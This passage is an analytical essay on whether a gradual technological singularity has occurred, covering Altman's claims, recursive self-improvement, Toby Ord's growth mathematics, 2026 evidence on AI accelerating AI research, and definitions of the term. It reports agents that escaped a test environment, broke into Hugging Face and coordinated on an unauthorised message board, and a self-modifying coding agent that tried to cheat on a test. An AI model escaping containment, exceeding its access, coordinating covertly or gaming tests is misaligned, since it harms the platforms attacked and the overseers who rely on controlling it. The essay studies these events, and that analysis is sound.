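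Matteo Wong complained in The Atlantic that Altman had changed the meaning of "singularity". The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes a similar complaint from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus about all the chief executives who make such claims, that "none of them has actually defined what they mean". Ray Kurzweil expected an unmistakable break, with AI at human level around 2029 and people merging with computers around 2045. In Altman's version, the change begins while people are in charge and daily life seems normal. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) points out in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that this lets anyone treat each new ability as another sign that the singularity has arrived.

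The philosopher Nick Bostrom has defended the idea that a threshold can be crossed without anyone noticing. He told Business Insider that someone falling into a large black hole would glide over the event horizon and everything would seem the same as before. That is true of black holes, but physicists can calculate where the horizon is from the black hole's mass, and nobody has a similar calculation for AI.

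### Altman's interest in the description

Altman runs a company that sells AI and needs enormous sums to build data centres. Faster, Please!'s *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* calls him "hardly a disinterested observer" and reads his essay as an attempt to persuade as well as inform. Altman may attract investors by claiming that the takeoff has started, and calm regulators by claiming that it will be gentle. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found it hard not to read Altman's closing wish for smooth and uneventful progress as a request to be left alone by regulators.

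The December remarks fit this picture less well. Altman said that governments would need to limit how far models get ahead of people, and that he was not very confident that full recursive self-improvement would go well. He found this hard to accept as a "natural-born tech accelerationist". He was asking for restrictions on what his own company is trying to build, although a leading company might still gain from limits that hold back its rivals.

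He also said that he could not make a confident prediction about 2029. His prediction horizon is therefore about three years, even though he knows more than most people about unreleased models. He wanted the limits so that people could "still understand and make good predictions about the future", a goal that makes sense only if the world has not yet passed the point where change becomes unpredictable.

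### The loops he describes

Altman's essay describes three feedback loops. In the main one, AI tools help researchers to make discoveries and build better AI systems. Altman accepted that this differs from a system updating its own code with no human help, and called it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". In the second, AI earns money that pays for more data centres, which run more powerful AI. Chip sales paid for chip research in a similar way. The third loop had not started, but Altman thought it was not far off. Companies would build the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, and those robots would then dig minerals, drive trucks and run factories to make more robots.

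As evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, Sam Altman reported that scientists were already saying AI had made them two or three times as productive. Robin Hanson asked why their wages had not doubled or tripled. Zvi Mowshowitz put this objection to an AI model. It replied that contracts and institutional pay scales keep wages from changing quickly, and that a rise of perhaps 10% was more likely. Wages are therefore a poor test of productivity, but scientists' impressions of their own productivity are not a good measure either.

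Even a real threefold gain could be a one-off, like that of the workshop that sold all its machines to furniture makers. So could the gain Altman has suggested, of doing a decade's research in a month. Research 120 times as fast would change the world, but a runaway also requires each new model to add more speed than the last.

In August 2026 people still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computers, according to Axios. Investors were betting that this would change. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, was leaving to start Discovery Loop, a company that plans to automate research and use its system first on its own AI designs. Another company, Recursive Superintelligence, had raised hundreds of millions of dollars. These investments reflect what well-informed people expect, but such people have lost a lot of money on new technology before.

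### Can a model with fixed weights improve itself?

Riemer and Peter (2026), who teach at the University of Sydney, argue in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* that no such loop exists. They define the singularity as the point where machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and begins to improve itself. They credit this definition to Vernor Vinge, though his was broader and included biological routes to superhuman intelligence.

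Riemer and Peter's main argument concerns a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it does. Training sets these numbers, and the company then freezes them. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents running on two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Riemer and Peter point out that the models were exactly the same after the break-in as before. To make them smarter, people would have to start another training run, with new data and tens of thousands of chips.

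This is a fair description of how companies run these models, but it does not rule out a loop. Engineers used each generation of processors to design the next, even though no processor redesigns itself. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord defines recursive self-improvement broadly enough to include systems that build an entirely new system and cases where people still do nearly all the work.

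Suppose a model writes part of the training code for its successor and produces some of the training data. People then train the successor, which writes better code and data for the model after that. The first model's weights never change, but each new model is better partly because of the previous model's work. Riemer and Peter grant that models already generate training data and write code for the systems around them, but reply that people start every round. This matters for who is in control, but we can infer little from it about how fast the loop can go, because starting a round takes almost no time.

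A 2025 experiment comes closer to a system that improves itself. Kahn (2025) reported in Fortune on the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own program. A language model with fixed weights suggests changes to the agent's tools and working methods. The system tries each new version on programming tests, then builds mostly on those that score well. On a set of real software repairs, the agent's score rose from 20% to 50%.

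So fixed weights do not prevent all self-improvement. However, the gains came from using the same model better, and they would presumably run out without a new model. The agent also tried to cheat on one of its tasks. The researchers caught this easily, but cheating is a problem for any loop that keeps whatever raises the score, because the score may rise without the system getting better.

Fixed weights probably matter most because they slow the loop. Bostrom sees the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, but he says working with today's AI is like working with a brilliant recruit who is always on the first day of the job. A human researcher can use what she learns from a failed experiment right away and for the rest of her career. A model can leave notes for later, but the lesson can't become part of its weights until the next training run.

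Riemer and Peter also object to the idea that AI could "surpass" people. AI beats nearly everyone at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do, so they see no single scale on which to compare the two. This is a good objection to saying that AI is smarter than people in general, but recursive self-improvement only requires AI to get better at AI research.

### Who was in control at Hugging Face

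Some people took the Hugging Face attack as a sign that the singularity had arrived. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group disagreed in an interview with Quiroz-Gutierrez. He accepted that escaping from a test environment was part of what people mean by a singularity, but he thought AI would also have to set its own goals and keep itself running. These agents were trying to finish a test that people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

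The investigation afterwards is harder to dismiss. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had discovered an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. The transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to go through them. Boeing's engineers can together explain a 747, but these investigators needed AI to find out what the agents had done. They did find out, though, and people could still switch the agents off after the attack.

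### How fast a loop can run

Ord is mainly interested in the mathematics of such loops. Many researchers describe them with the growth equation dx/dt = a x^(1+b), where x is now the ability of AI systems. In that equation, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that this is a feature of the equation, not of faster-than-exponential growth in general.

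If x grows at a speed f(x), then each small gain dx takes a time of dx/f(x). Adding up these times gives the total time needed to reach infinity:

total time = ∫ dx / f(x), from the starting level to infinity

If x grows at the rate f(x) = x², it reaches infinity in a finite time. If f(x) = x log x, it never reaches infinity, but it eventually outgrows every exponential. Starting from 2, it reaches about 7 after one unit of time, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three.

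Few formulas behave this way when growth is continuous, because growth has to stay in a narrow band just above exponential. But a continuous equation assumes that every tiny improvement immediately helps with the next, and a better AI model can't help until somebody has built it. Ord therefore looks at growth in separate rounds and calls the time for one round the generation time. This changes the results a great deal, as three imaginary loops show. Each starts with x = 2, and the first round takes a year.

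| Loop | x at year 1 | x at year 2 | x at year 3 | x at year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every round takes a year and doubles x | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 |
| Every round takes a year and squares x | 4 | 16 | 256 | 4.3 billion |
| Every round takes half as long as the last and adds 1 to x | 3 | infinite | – | – |

The second loop grows far faster than an exponential, but x is still finite in every year. The third loop gains the least in each round, but it is the only one that reaches infinity, because its rounds take 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/4 year and so on. These times add up to 2 years, so infinitely many rounds fit into two years.

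Ord proves that a loop running in rounds reaches infinity at a finite date only if the gains add up without limit and the rounds take a finite total time. Rounds can keep getting shorter and still fail the second condition. If they take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total time has no limit, so the loop can't reach infinity by any date, however large the gain per round.

In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined a loop like the third one. Suppose AI does the research that keeps computers getting faster, and the first doubling of their speed takes two years. The AI then runs on computers that are twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, until the speed becomes infinite after four years.

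Real rounds can only get so short, because training runs, tests and factories all need some minimum time. If the third loop in the table can't complete a round in less than a week, it stops accelerating after six rounds, and from then on x rises by only 1 a week. Ord thinks that AI could shorten training for a while, but that generation times would eventually reach a minimum.

The minimum time for one round of improvement differs from loop to loop. An agent like the Darwin Gödel Machine can quickly try a change to its own program, but a new model takes much longer to develop, and a new chip can take years. The fastest loop may therefore run out of improvements when the slower ones have hardly begun.

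Ord's result makes a singularity in the strict mathematical sense unlikely, but it is much less of an obstacle to I. J. Good's intelligence explosion. In the second loop, x grows two billion-fold in five years without becoming infinite, and the distinction would not matter to people living through those years.

Researchers have no agreed scale for intelligence, so some measure how efficiently AI uses computing power instead. Greater efficiency lets a company run more copies of an AI researcher on the same chips. Ord describes this as an explosion of labour, since each copy may be no cleverer than before. He adds that an AI could also work on improving its intelligence, so models that track only efficiency may underestimate what would happen.

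### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The evidence from 2026 is mixed, partly because people have measured different things. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company's internal index of its models' abilities had been rising at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

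AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code at the time, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, which may help explain the steady trend. If every change took equal effort and the other 12% took no time, coding would be only about 1.14 times as fast. The real speedup is probably larger, since AI must also save time on the changes that people steer. But coding is only part of AI research, and experiments still need computers and time.

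The lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to take a different view in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true if AI does a large share of the work while the work gets harder, as it did in chips. Progress would then stay on trend, but would have fallen below it without AI. The situation may also have changed in the weeks between them. Still, the October finding is based on measurements, while Kavukcuoglu was an executive talking about his own products.

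METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) is the best evidence of an acceleration. It uses figures from OpenAI on how well the company's models predict text they have not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the piece that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. If p is always 0.5, the loss is 0.69, and if p is always 0.6, the loss is 0.51.

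METR calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which predict the loss from the size of the model and the amount of training, would have suggested a slowdown.

This is a large change, but it covers less than a year and one company. The figures also don't show what caused it. OpenAI may have had better data or better training methods, and either AI or human researchers may have found those methods. If the test text includes recent code written by AI, later models may also predict it better simply because it looks like their own output. And predicting code well is not the same as doing good research. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) said that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, so it put the biggest effects in the future.

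The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reports that all its authors now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow AI development a lot. Before the update, the author who expected it soonest gave even odds of it arriving before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

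These are forecasts, so they can't show that anything has already happened. Their main evidence, though, is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab. That is a narrow basis for such a big change of view, and it doesn't fit well with what Google DeepMind measured in its own work.

The METR result, if AI did cause it, is hard to reconcile with a gradual singularity. A sevenfold change of pace within about a year is a break in the trend, not the one smooth curve that Altman described. Google DeepMind's steady index fits his curve much better, but it shows no sign of a threshold. Believers in a gradual singularity would need to find feedback that has strengthened slowly over a long time, and neither company's figures show that.

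### One expert in every subject

In Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today*, the economist Noah Smith argues that AI can count as superintelligent without beating people at everything or improving itself.

A century ago, Smith says, most people would have counted fast calculation and a good memory as intelligence. Then computers far outdid people at both, and the word came to mean whatever computers still could not do, such as using language and recognising loose patterns. AI models can now do these things about as well as a fairly smart person. They also have computers' older strengths, including speed and an enormous memory. The combination lets them do things no human can, such as reading a whole scientific literature in minutes.

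Smith accepts that AI is worse than people at some tasks. But he points out that chimpanzees have better working memory than humans and his rabbit has sharper hearing, and nobody concludes from this that humans aren't really intelligent. He thinks AI may never be much better than thoughtful people at taste and judgment, because people may already be close to the limit.

Smith's argument fits the claim of a gradual singularity better than Altman's does. Smith calls language models a possible "last mile" because most of the superhuman abilities had built up over decades and were in place before 2022. But a computer that could store every scientific paper and understand none of them could not act as an expert in anything. The useful combination of these abilities arrived in a few years.

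Breadth is central to Smith's case. One person can be an expert in one or two complex subjects, he writes, while "an AI can be an expert in all of them at once". He thinks this lets AI overcome what Benjamin Jones calls the burden of knowledge. A reader who had studied number theory agreed, pointing out that Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem needed a link that Gerhard Frey had noticed, and that few people know two distant branches of mathematics well enough to see such links. Another reader, a physicist, asks a model whether an idea from his field exists elsewhere under a different name, and often gets a list of several fields that invented it separately.

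AI may therefore look like a new universal scholar, and it has a better claim to the title than Thomas Young had. Riemer and Peter, who are not AI enthusiasts, agree that a model has trained on more text than anyone could read in a thousand lifetimes. Scientists who can't keep up with new papers can at least ask a model about them. But specialists overtook Young in several of his subjects, and it is fair to compare AI with specialists too. AI does very well in mathematics, but to be a universal scholar it would also have to match the best people in every other subject.

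The text that models learn from also omits much knowledge, such as the practical skill that Thomas Thwaites lacked when he smelted iron, or which impurity was vital to Fogbank. A model connected to the booking systems might learn what Friedrich Hayek's shipping agent knows, but it would have to look the information up, as the agent does.

Smith describes how OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, where it proposed experiments and used the results to choose the next ones. The system tested about 6,000 combinations in each round. By an estimate that Smith quotes, a human researcher manages 20 to 30 in a good month, so one round would have taken a researcher about twenty years. The work cut the cost of making a protein by 40%, which is a valuable saving but much smaller than the increase in the number of experiments.

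Smith himself was unsure whether AI was already speeding up science as a whole, since many of the extra papers seemed low-quality. He also did not think that superintelligence had escaped control. He thought AI could take over only if it also had lasting autonomy and memory, very capable robots, and a production chain that ran without people. He suggested restricting at least one of these.

If Smith is right about breadth, believers in a gradual singularity have a problem using the loss of mastery as their test. A machine that mastered all human knowledge would remove that sign just when most other people would say the singularity had begun. Believers could answer that only human minds count. But then such a machine would make no difference to the test, because people would still know as little of the whole as before, and they would depend on the machine to tell them about the rest.

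## What the cases share, and whether the definition empties the word

If civilisation has passed through a gradual singularity, the seven cases should show signs of it at roughly the same time. The table compares them.

| Case | Feedback? | Did the growth rate rise? | Knowledge beyond one person? | Unpredictable? | Any agent more capable than people? | When? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial revolution | Yes | Yes, far above the farming rate | Yes, but already before it | In detail, less so in total output | No | About 1750–1918, or still under way |
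| World population and output | Yes, until the late 1960s | Yes, then it fell | Not measured | The 1960 formula missed the slowdown | No | Until the 1960s |
| Computer chips | Yes | No, density doubled every two years | Yes | No, the 1975 forecast held for decades | No | Since 1971 |
| Universal scholar | Not needed | Not clearly | Yes | Not tested | No, though groups know more | About 1550 for all learning |
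| Mathematics | Little before 2026 | Not clearly before 2026 | Yes | Yes, in 2026 | At finding some proofs, in 2026 | By the 1950s, then 2026 |
| Inventors and scientists | Yes, but narrowing weakens it | No | Yes | No sign of it | No | Gradually since the 1960s |
| AI that helps to build AI | Yes, with people involved | Disputed | Yes | Partly | At some tasks | Since about 2025 |

In six of the seven cases, knowledge grew beyond what one person could learn, and five of the seven had clear feedback. But the growth rate clearly rose in only two, the industrial revolution and world population, and these overlap. Before 2025, no case involved an agent more capable than people in Vernor Vinge's sense. The most common sign is therefore also the weakest, because even without any feedback, a library can grow to hold more than one person could learn.

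The losses of mastery also don't coincide with faster economic growth. Learning as a whole became too much for one person to master by about 1550, two centuries before growth sped up. Many single fields became too large between 1900 and 1970, and growth slowed soon afterwards. If specialists get more done than generalists, losing mastery could lead to faster growth after a delay, which may well partly explain the industrial revolution. But the narrowing of the twentieth century should then have led to another acceleration, and there was no sign of one before 2026.

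### Which definitions history already meets

Whether a singularity has happened depends on the definition. In *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010), Anders Sandberg listed nine definitions from the literature and warned that many writers, including Vinge in his 1993 essay, combine several of them.

| Definition | Meaning | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | Yes |
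| Self-improving technology | Better technology helps people develop new technology faster | Yes, for example in chip design |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | No, though AI now helps with AI research |
| Superintelligence | Something smarter than humans comes into existence | Not before 2025, and disputed since |
| Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman intelligence makes the future impossible to predict | Depends on the observer |
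| Phase transition | Society or life shifts to a new form of organisation | Yes, on a broad reading |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection makes the world richer but less stable, until a crisis changes how it works | No |
| Inflexion point | Growth in technology or the economy stops speeding up and starts to slow | Not clearly, but population has passed one |
| Infinite progress | The rate of progress becomes infinite at a finite date | No |

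History clearly meets the definitions of a singularity based on accelerating change and self-improving technology. These definitions are close to the first premise of the gradual claim, so people who make that claim are using the word in an established way. Sandberg also allows for singularities that unfold over historical time, so the one they describe isn't ruled out just because it is slow.

The phase transition is a more doubtful case. One version is a metasystem transition, in which separate systems join into a larger one with a new level of control, as single cells did when they formed the first animals. Sandberg counts the formation of societies as another example. If such transitions count as singularities, there have been several, and the earliest came long before humans existed.

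Inflexion points are easier to calculate. Sandberg describes growth towards a ceiling with the equation

dX/dt = r (K − X) X

where X is the size of whatever is growing, K is the ceiling and r is a constant. The yearly increase is largest when X is half of K. World population's yearly increase peaked at about 90 million around 1990, when there were about 5.3 billion people. That implies a ceiling of about 10.6 billion, and United Nations forecasters expect a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. In this sense population went through a singularity around 1990, but it was the point where growth began to run out, which is nearly the opposite of what most people mean by the word.

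Sandberg also describes a model that fits the loss of mastery well. In it, human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises by the same amount every year, so machines are far behind for a long time and then overtake people without any acceleration. The stock of knowledge can overtake what one person can learn in the same way. The consequences differ because a machine that overtook people could do things they can't, while a library can't do anything until people use it.

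Some definitions are stricter. Thorstad, following Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012) in *Singularity Hypotheses*, requires some quantity whose growth accelerates and leads to a discontinuity in human history. The industrial revolution meets this definition, but progress in chips since 1971 doesn't, because it did not accelerate. Eden (2016), in *The Technological Singularity*, adds superintelligence, which excludes the industrial revolution too. But he based his definition on accounts of a singularity expected by the middle of this century, so past events unsurprisingly fail to meet it.

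### The triviality objection

If ordinary progress is enough for a singularity, the word may no longer mean anything distinctive. This is the triviality objection, and there are four arguments for it.

One objection to the definition is that too many things qualify. Farmers produced enough food to support toolmakers, who made better farm tools. Writing let people build on the work of strangers, including those who had worked out how to write better books. Any division of labour leaves each person ignorant of what the others know, and Bronze Age smiths already depended on distant miners. In his essay for The Technium, Kevin Kelly writes that if evolution counts as a kind of learning, intelligence has been improving itself all along, with no break anywhere.

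Believers could answer this by requiring a large change in the growth rate. By Robin Hanson's estimates, farming and industry would then count as singularities, but writing would not. This fix is sensible, but it excludes the decades since 1970, which most believers in a gradual singularity want to include.

Another argument is that the claim gives no reason to expect anything different from ordinary progress. It's hard to find anything about 2035 on which an economist who thinks the singularity happened decades ago should bet differently from one who thinks technology has simply kept improving. By contrast, Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to replace human researchers would produce a century of technological progress in a decade. If such AI arrives and progress stays at its usual pace, that prediction will be wrong.

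The gradual claim could be tested in a similar way. If people are losing the ability to predict technology, ten-year forecasts from 2015 should have turned out worse than those from 1955. The comparison would be difficult because forecasters in the two periods chose different questions, but the result could at least count against the claim. *The Singularity is Nonsense* argues that prediction does not break down at any one date, since some things are unpredictable within seconds and others are predictable for billions of years. That is a reason to expect no clear result from the comparison.

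Critics can also object that believers keep the drama of the old word while changing its meaning. According to Mareš (2026), people now broadly understand the singularity as a hypothetical point at which AI surpasses all human intellectual abilities and begins to develop on its own. Someone who hears that it has already happened will probably think of that, and may reason like this:

1. The singularity is the point at which no one can master all knowledge.
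2. That point has passed.
3. After the singularity, people no longer control technology.
4. So people no longer control technology.

The argument fails because "singularity" has one meaning in the first line and another in the third. Few people would state the argument so openly, but a headline can have the same effect. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* similarly distinguishes a weak use of the word, for a trend that turns from slow to fast, from one that implies disruption in every part of life at once. Sam Altman's changing use of the word can cause the same confusion.

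Vinge thought even the looser idea depended on the stricter one. In a 2008 interview, which Orban published as *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he said that without something smarter than humans, progress probably wouldn't become too fast for people to understand.

### Rescaling a 3% growth curve

The remaining argument that the definition is trivial is mathematical. An exponential curve has no special point, so the singularity is, in Kelly's phrase, always near. If output grows by 3% a year, a chart of the past hundred years drawn in 1926 shows the same curve as one drawn in 2026, as long as each chart is just tall enough to fit its latest figure.

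| Years before the chart ends | Year on the 1926 chart | Year on the 2026 chart | Height, as a share of the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1826 | 1926 | 5% |
| 75 | 1851 | 1951 | 11% |
| 50 | 1876 | 1976 | 23% |
| 25 | 1901 | 2001 | 48% |
| 0 | 1926 | 2026 | 100% |

The two curves are identical. More than half of each curve's rise comes in its last 25 years, so the person in 1926 sees a takeoff that began around 1901. On the later chart, the rise from 1901 to 1926 takes up less than 3% of the height, and the takeoff seems to begin around 2001.

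This happens with any exponential, because

1.03^(t + 100) = 1.03^100 × 1.03^t

Moving the chart forward by a century multiplies every value by the same number, about 19, and the new scale cancels out that factor. CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* makes the related point that exponential growth is very common and does not by itself make a quantity special.

Kelly's own example is Ray Kurzweil's chart "Countdown to Singularity", which shows major events arriving ever closer together. Kurzweil's line stopped about thirty years before the present. When the blogger Kevin Drum extended it to the present, it seemed to show that the singularity was happening now.

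In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) answered that he meant something like the event horizon of a black hole, which is difficult to see past from outside, and had never meant a point where anything becomes infinite. That answers the charge of bad mathematics. But such a horizon depends on what people can foresee, so a growth chart can't show where it is.

A reader made a better objection when Kelly reposted the essay in 2026. Kelly's argument concerns the rate of change, the reader wrote, but in a phase transition the rules change suddenly even though the underlying quantity changes smoothly. For example, if the air above a puddle cools steadily from 5°C to −5°C, a chart of the air temperature is a straight line with no special point, yet the puddle starts to freeze once the air is cold enough. Kelly agreed, admitted he had confused phase transitions with the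 intelligence explosion, and said that a phase transition could come any day.

So rescaling shows only that the threshold can't be on the curve. Believers in a gradual singularity can still say that something "froze" as knowledge grew, but besides pointing to that growth, they would have to name what changed, such as a way of organising research that became impossible at a certain size.

The curve also can't extend back indefinitely. World output is now about $120 trillion a year. If it had grown by 3% a year for the past thousand years, the world would have produced less than $20 worth of goods in 1026. Growth must therefore have been much slower for most of that time, and the change to a faster rate is real, however the curve is rescaled. Bostrom notes in *Superintelligence* that people in earlier times might have found it preposterous that the economy would one day double several times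 in a single lifetime.

In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge explained that a singularity in mathematics is a place where some regularity is lost. Steady 3% growth is regular, whereas the industrial revolution broke with the earlier pattern. The argument from rescaling therefore weakens Cosma Shalizi's version of the claim only a little, and much less than it weakens any version that depends on steady growth since 1970.

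### Names for changes without a date

Historians disagree about when the industrial revolution began and ended, but they still find the name useful. A gradual singularity doesn't need an exact date either, because two periods can differ without a sharp boundary between them.

This is a good answer to the complaint that the claim is vague, but the triviality objection is about how much the word covers. "Industrial revolution" is useful partly because most times and places have not had one. Sixteenth-century Spain had ships, printing presses and an empire, but no industrial revolution. If a singularity requires only that no one can master all knowledge, Spain had already been through one by then. The definition would clearly exclude only very small societies in which each adult knew nearly everything the others did. The distinction between those societies and the rest is real, but anthropologists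 already have many words for it.

Alexander Chislenko, who wrote about technology and AI, defended a different version in the 1998 debate. He argued that the singularity had "already arrived" for most people, because nobody had a good model of how civilisation develops and most people had never tried to form one. He preferred the term "Concept Horizon", because a horizon depends on the observer, can have many points of entry and is never quite reached.

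On this view, anyone who asks whether the singularity has happened has to say for whom, so a programmer and a farmer might give different answers in the same year. But Chislenko also expected the future to stay about as confusing to most people as change went on. If they were just as confused before, it's hard to see what threshold they have crossed. He also thought that groups of researchers might get better at predicting the whole system even as individuals fell behind, in which case the horizon would move further away for the groups.

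Chislenko was wary of growth curves, too. He recalled working out with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. People had watched the growth of population and then of energy use, and each had slowed. Next they watched the expansion into space, but they turned to computers before it had time to slow. He suspected that people pay most attention to whatever is about to peak. Vinge agreed that this happens, but thought computing power was worth watching for a separate reason, which was that it might plausibly lead to superhuman intelligence.

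Max More, a philosopher and a founder of the extropian movement, forecast gradual change but dropped the word "singularity". "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity", he wrote. He expected machines to become smarter than people eventually, though the largest improvements might take decades or even centuries. The machines would still need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and companies. He pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity seemed to improve.

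Max More kept superintelligence but dropped the sudden break. Believers in a gradual singularity drop superintelligence too, yet they keep the word "singularity". "Surge" would fit most of what they describe without implying that people had lost control. It would not fit the last few decades of progress in chips, because the growth rate did not rise sharply.

Another participant, Peter McCluskey, suggested "transcendence" instead. Vinge rather liked the word but worried about its religious overtones. He admitted that the greatest weakness of "singularity" was probably that it suggests something becoming infinite.

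### Bostrom's three components

Changing the name does not help if people still disagree about what it refers to. In his comment for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Nick Bostrom advised separating three ideas. He called them verticality, meaning extremely fast technological development, superintelligence, and unpredictability, meaning a point beyond which people can foresee almost nothing. (Hanson also invited Shalizi, Brad DeLong and Kelly to take part, but none of them sent a comment.)

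Vinge seemed to believe in all three. Bostrom asked what people should say if the first two came true but the future remained predictable. They could say that there had been no singularity, or that there had been one and Vinge was wrong about its nature. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but thought it worth settling so that people don't talk past each other.

The case for a gradual singularity varies by component. Development in the nineteenth century was very fast compared with earlier centuries, so there is a case for verticality in that period, but the case is much weaker for the decades after 1970. Superintelligence plays no part in the claim unless companies count as superintelligent. Bostrom thought the remaining component, unpredictability, was a very strong claim. It means that people can't know anything about the future, and if that were true, they would have no reason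 to try to steer events.

Bostrom doubted that even superintelligence would make the future so opaque. For instance, he expected that competing agents would still behave in some of the ways economists predict. In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) quotes this comment and defends a narrower idea, that a person can't predict every decision of a smarter system, because anyone who could would be just as smart. But people may still predict the result. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue didn't know which moves it would make, but they knew it would try to win.

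Something similar is true of large human systems, even when no smarter mind is involved. No one can predict every price in a city tomorrow, but nearly everyone can predict that the shops will sell bread. This weaker unpredictability is common in history, but it is as old as markets, so it can't mark a threshold in recent decades.

Vinge replied to Bostrom that verticality was just a plausible side effect of superintelligence. They agreed that if people could build almost any object atom by atom but had no superintelligence, it would not be a singularity. Progress would be very fast compared with 1998, but people would still have to solve enormous design problems. By that standard, nothing in the first six cases qualifies before the AI results of 2026.

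### A dispute from 2022

A dispute on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, shows what happens when nobody separates the components. In 2022 a contributor claimed that people were already living in a "slow rolling singularity". Of Eliezer Yudkowsky's three schools, the contributor judged accelerating change the most accurate and the intelligence explosion the least, and rejected the view that no singularity would happen.

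The main evidence was that AI had beaten professional Go players and that companies had then invested billions of dollars. The contributor also cited GPT-3, a language model from 2020 that had scored 70.3% on a test of common sense, and claimed that an AI takeover had become unavoidable at some point between the Go victories and early 2022.

One critic answered that there was no singularity, so nobody could write a retrospective on it. Another thought the important threshold was AI improving itself without human researchers, which it still couldn't do. The contributor then explained that AI was on the early part of an exponential curve, and in 50 to 100 years would change the world enough to deserve the word "singularity". This was a large concession, because it replaced the post's claim that something had already happened with a forecast.

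They also argued about Landauer's limit, the minimum energy an ordinary computer must use to erase a bit of information. The contributor thought this limit would stop an AI from becoming vastly smarter within weeks, because it would first have to obtain more energy. Critics replied that one can conclude little from the limit without many further assumptions, such as how efficiently the AI uses its computers. An AI could also get more from the same energy by finding a better design. One critic asked whether an intelligence explosion that took a week instead of a day should be called an "intelligence sirocco", after the warm wind.

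| Point in dispute | Fact or word? | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Had the singularity begun by 2022? | Mostly word | An agreed definition, since both sides knew what AI could do at the time |
| Does Landauer's limit prevent a fast takeoff? | Fact | Estimates of how much more efficient AI could become |
| Do existing scaling laws limit future AI? | Fact | Whether new methods beat them |
| Is a week too slow for an explosion? | Word | A decision about how to use "explosion" |
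| Had people passed a point of no return? | Fact, but hard to test | Showing what people could prevent before it and not after |

Later evidence bears on some of the factual points. OpenAI's pretraining results improved faster in 2026 than standard scaling laws suggested, which supports the critics who thought such laws were not a fixed limit. But in late 2026, most code changes at Google DeepMind still required a person's help. No experiment could settle whether the singularity had begun by 2022, because the two sides would have described the same events differently.

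One commenter offered better terms, "zoom" for the period in which AI speeds up AI research by working with people and "foom" for the later stage in which AI improves itself without them. Using these, the contributor could have said that zoom had begun, and most of the critics could have agreed while still arguing about when foom would come.

The contributor also advised that AI safety researchers still had time to learn from experiments and should not wait for an obvious warning. This advice does not depend on the word "singularity" either. Whether it was good advice depends on how fast AI improves and how clearly people can foresee the improvement.
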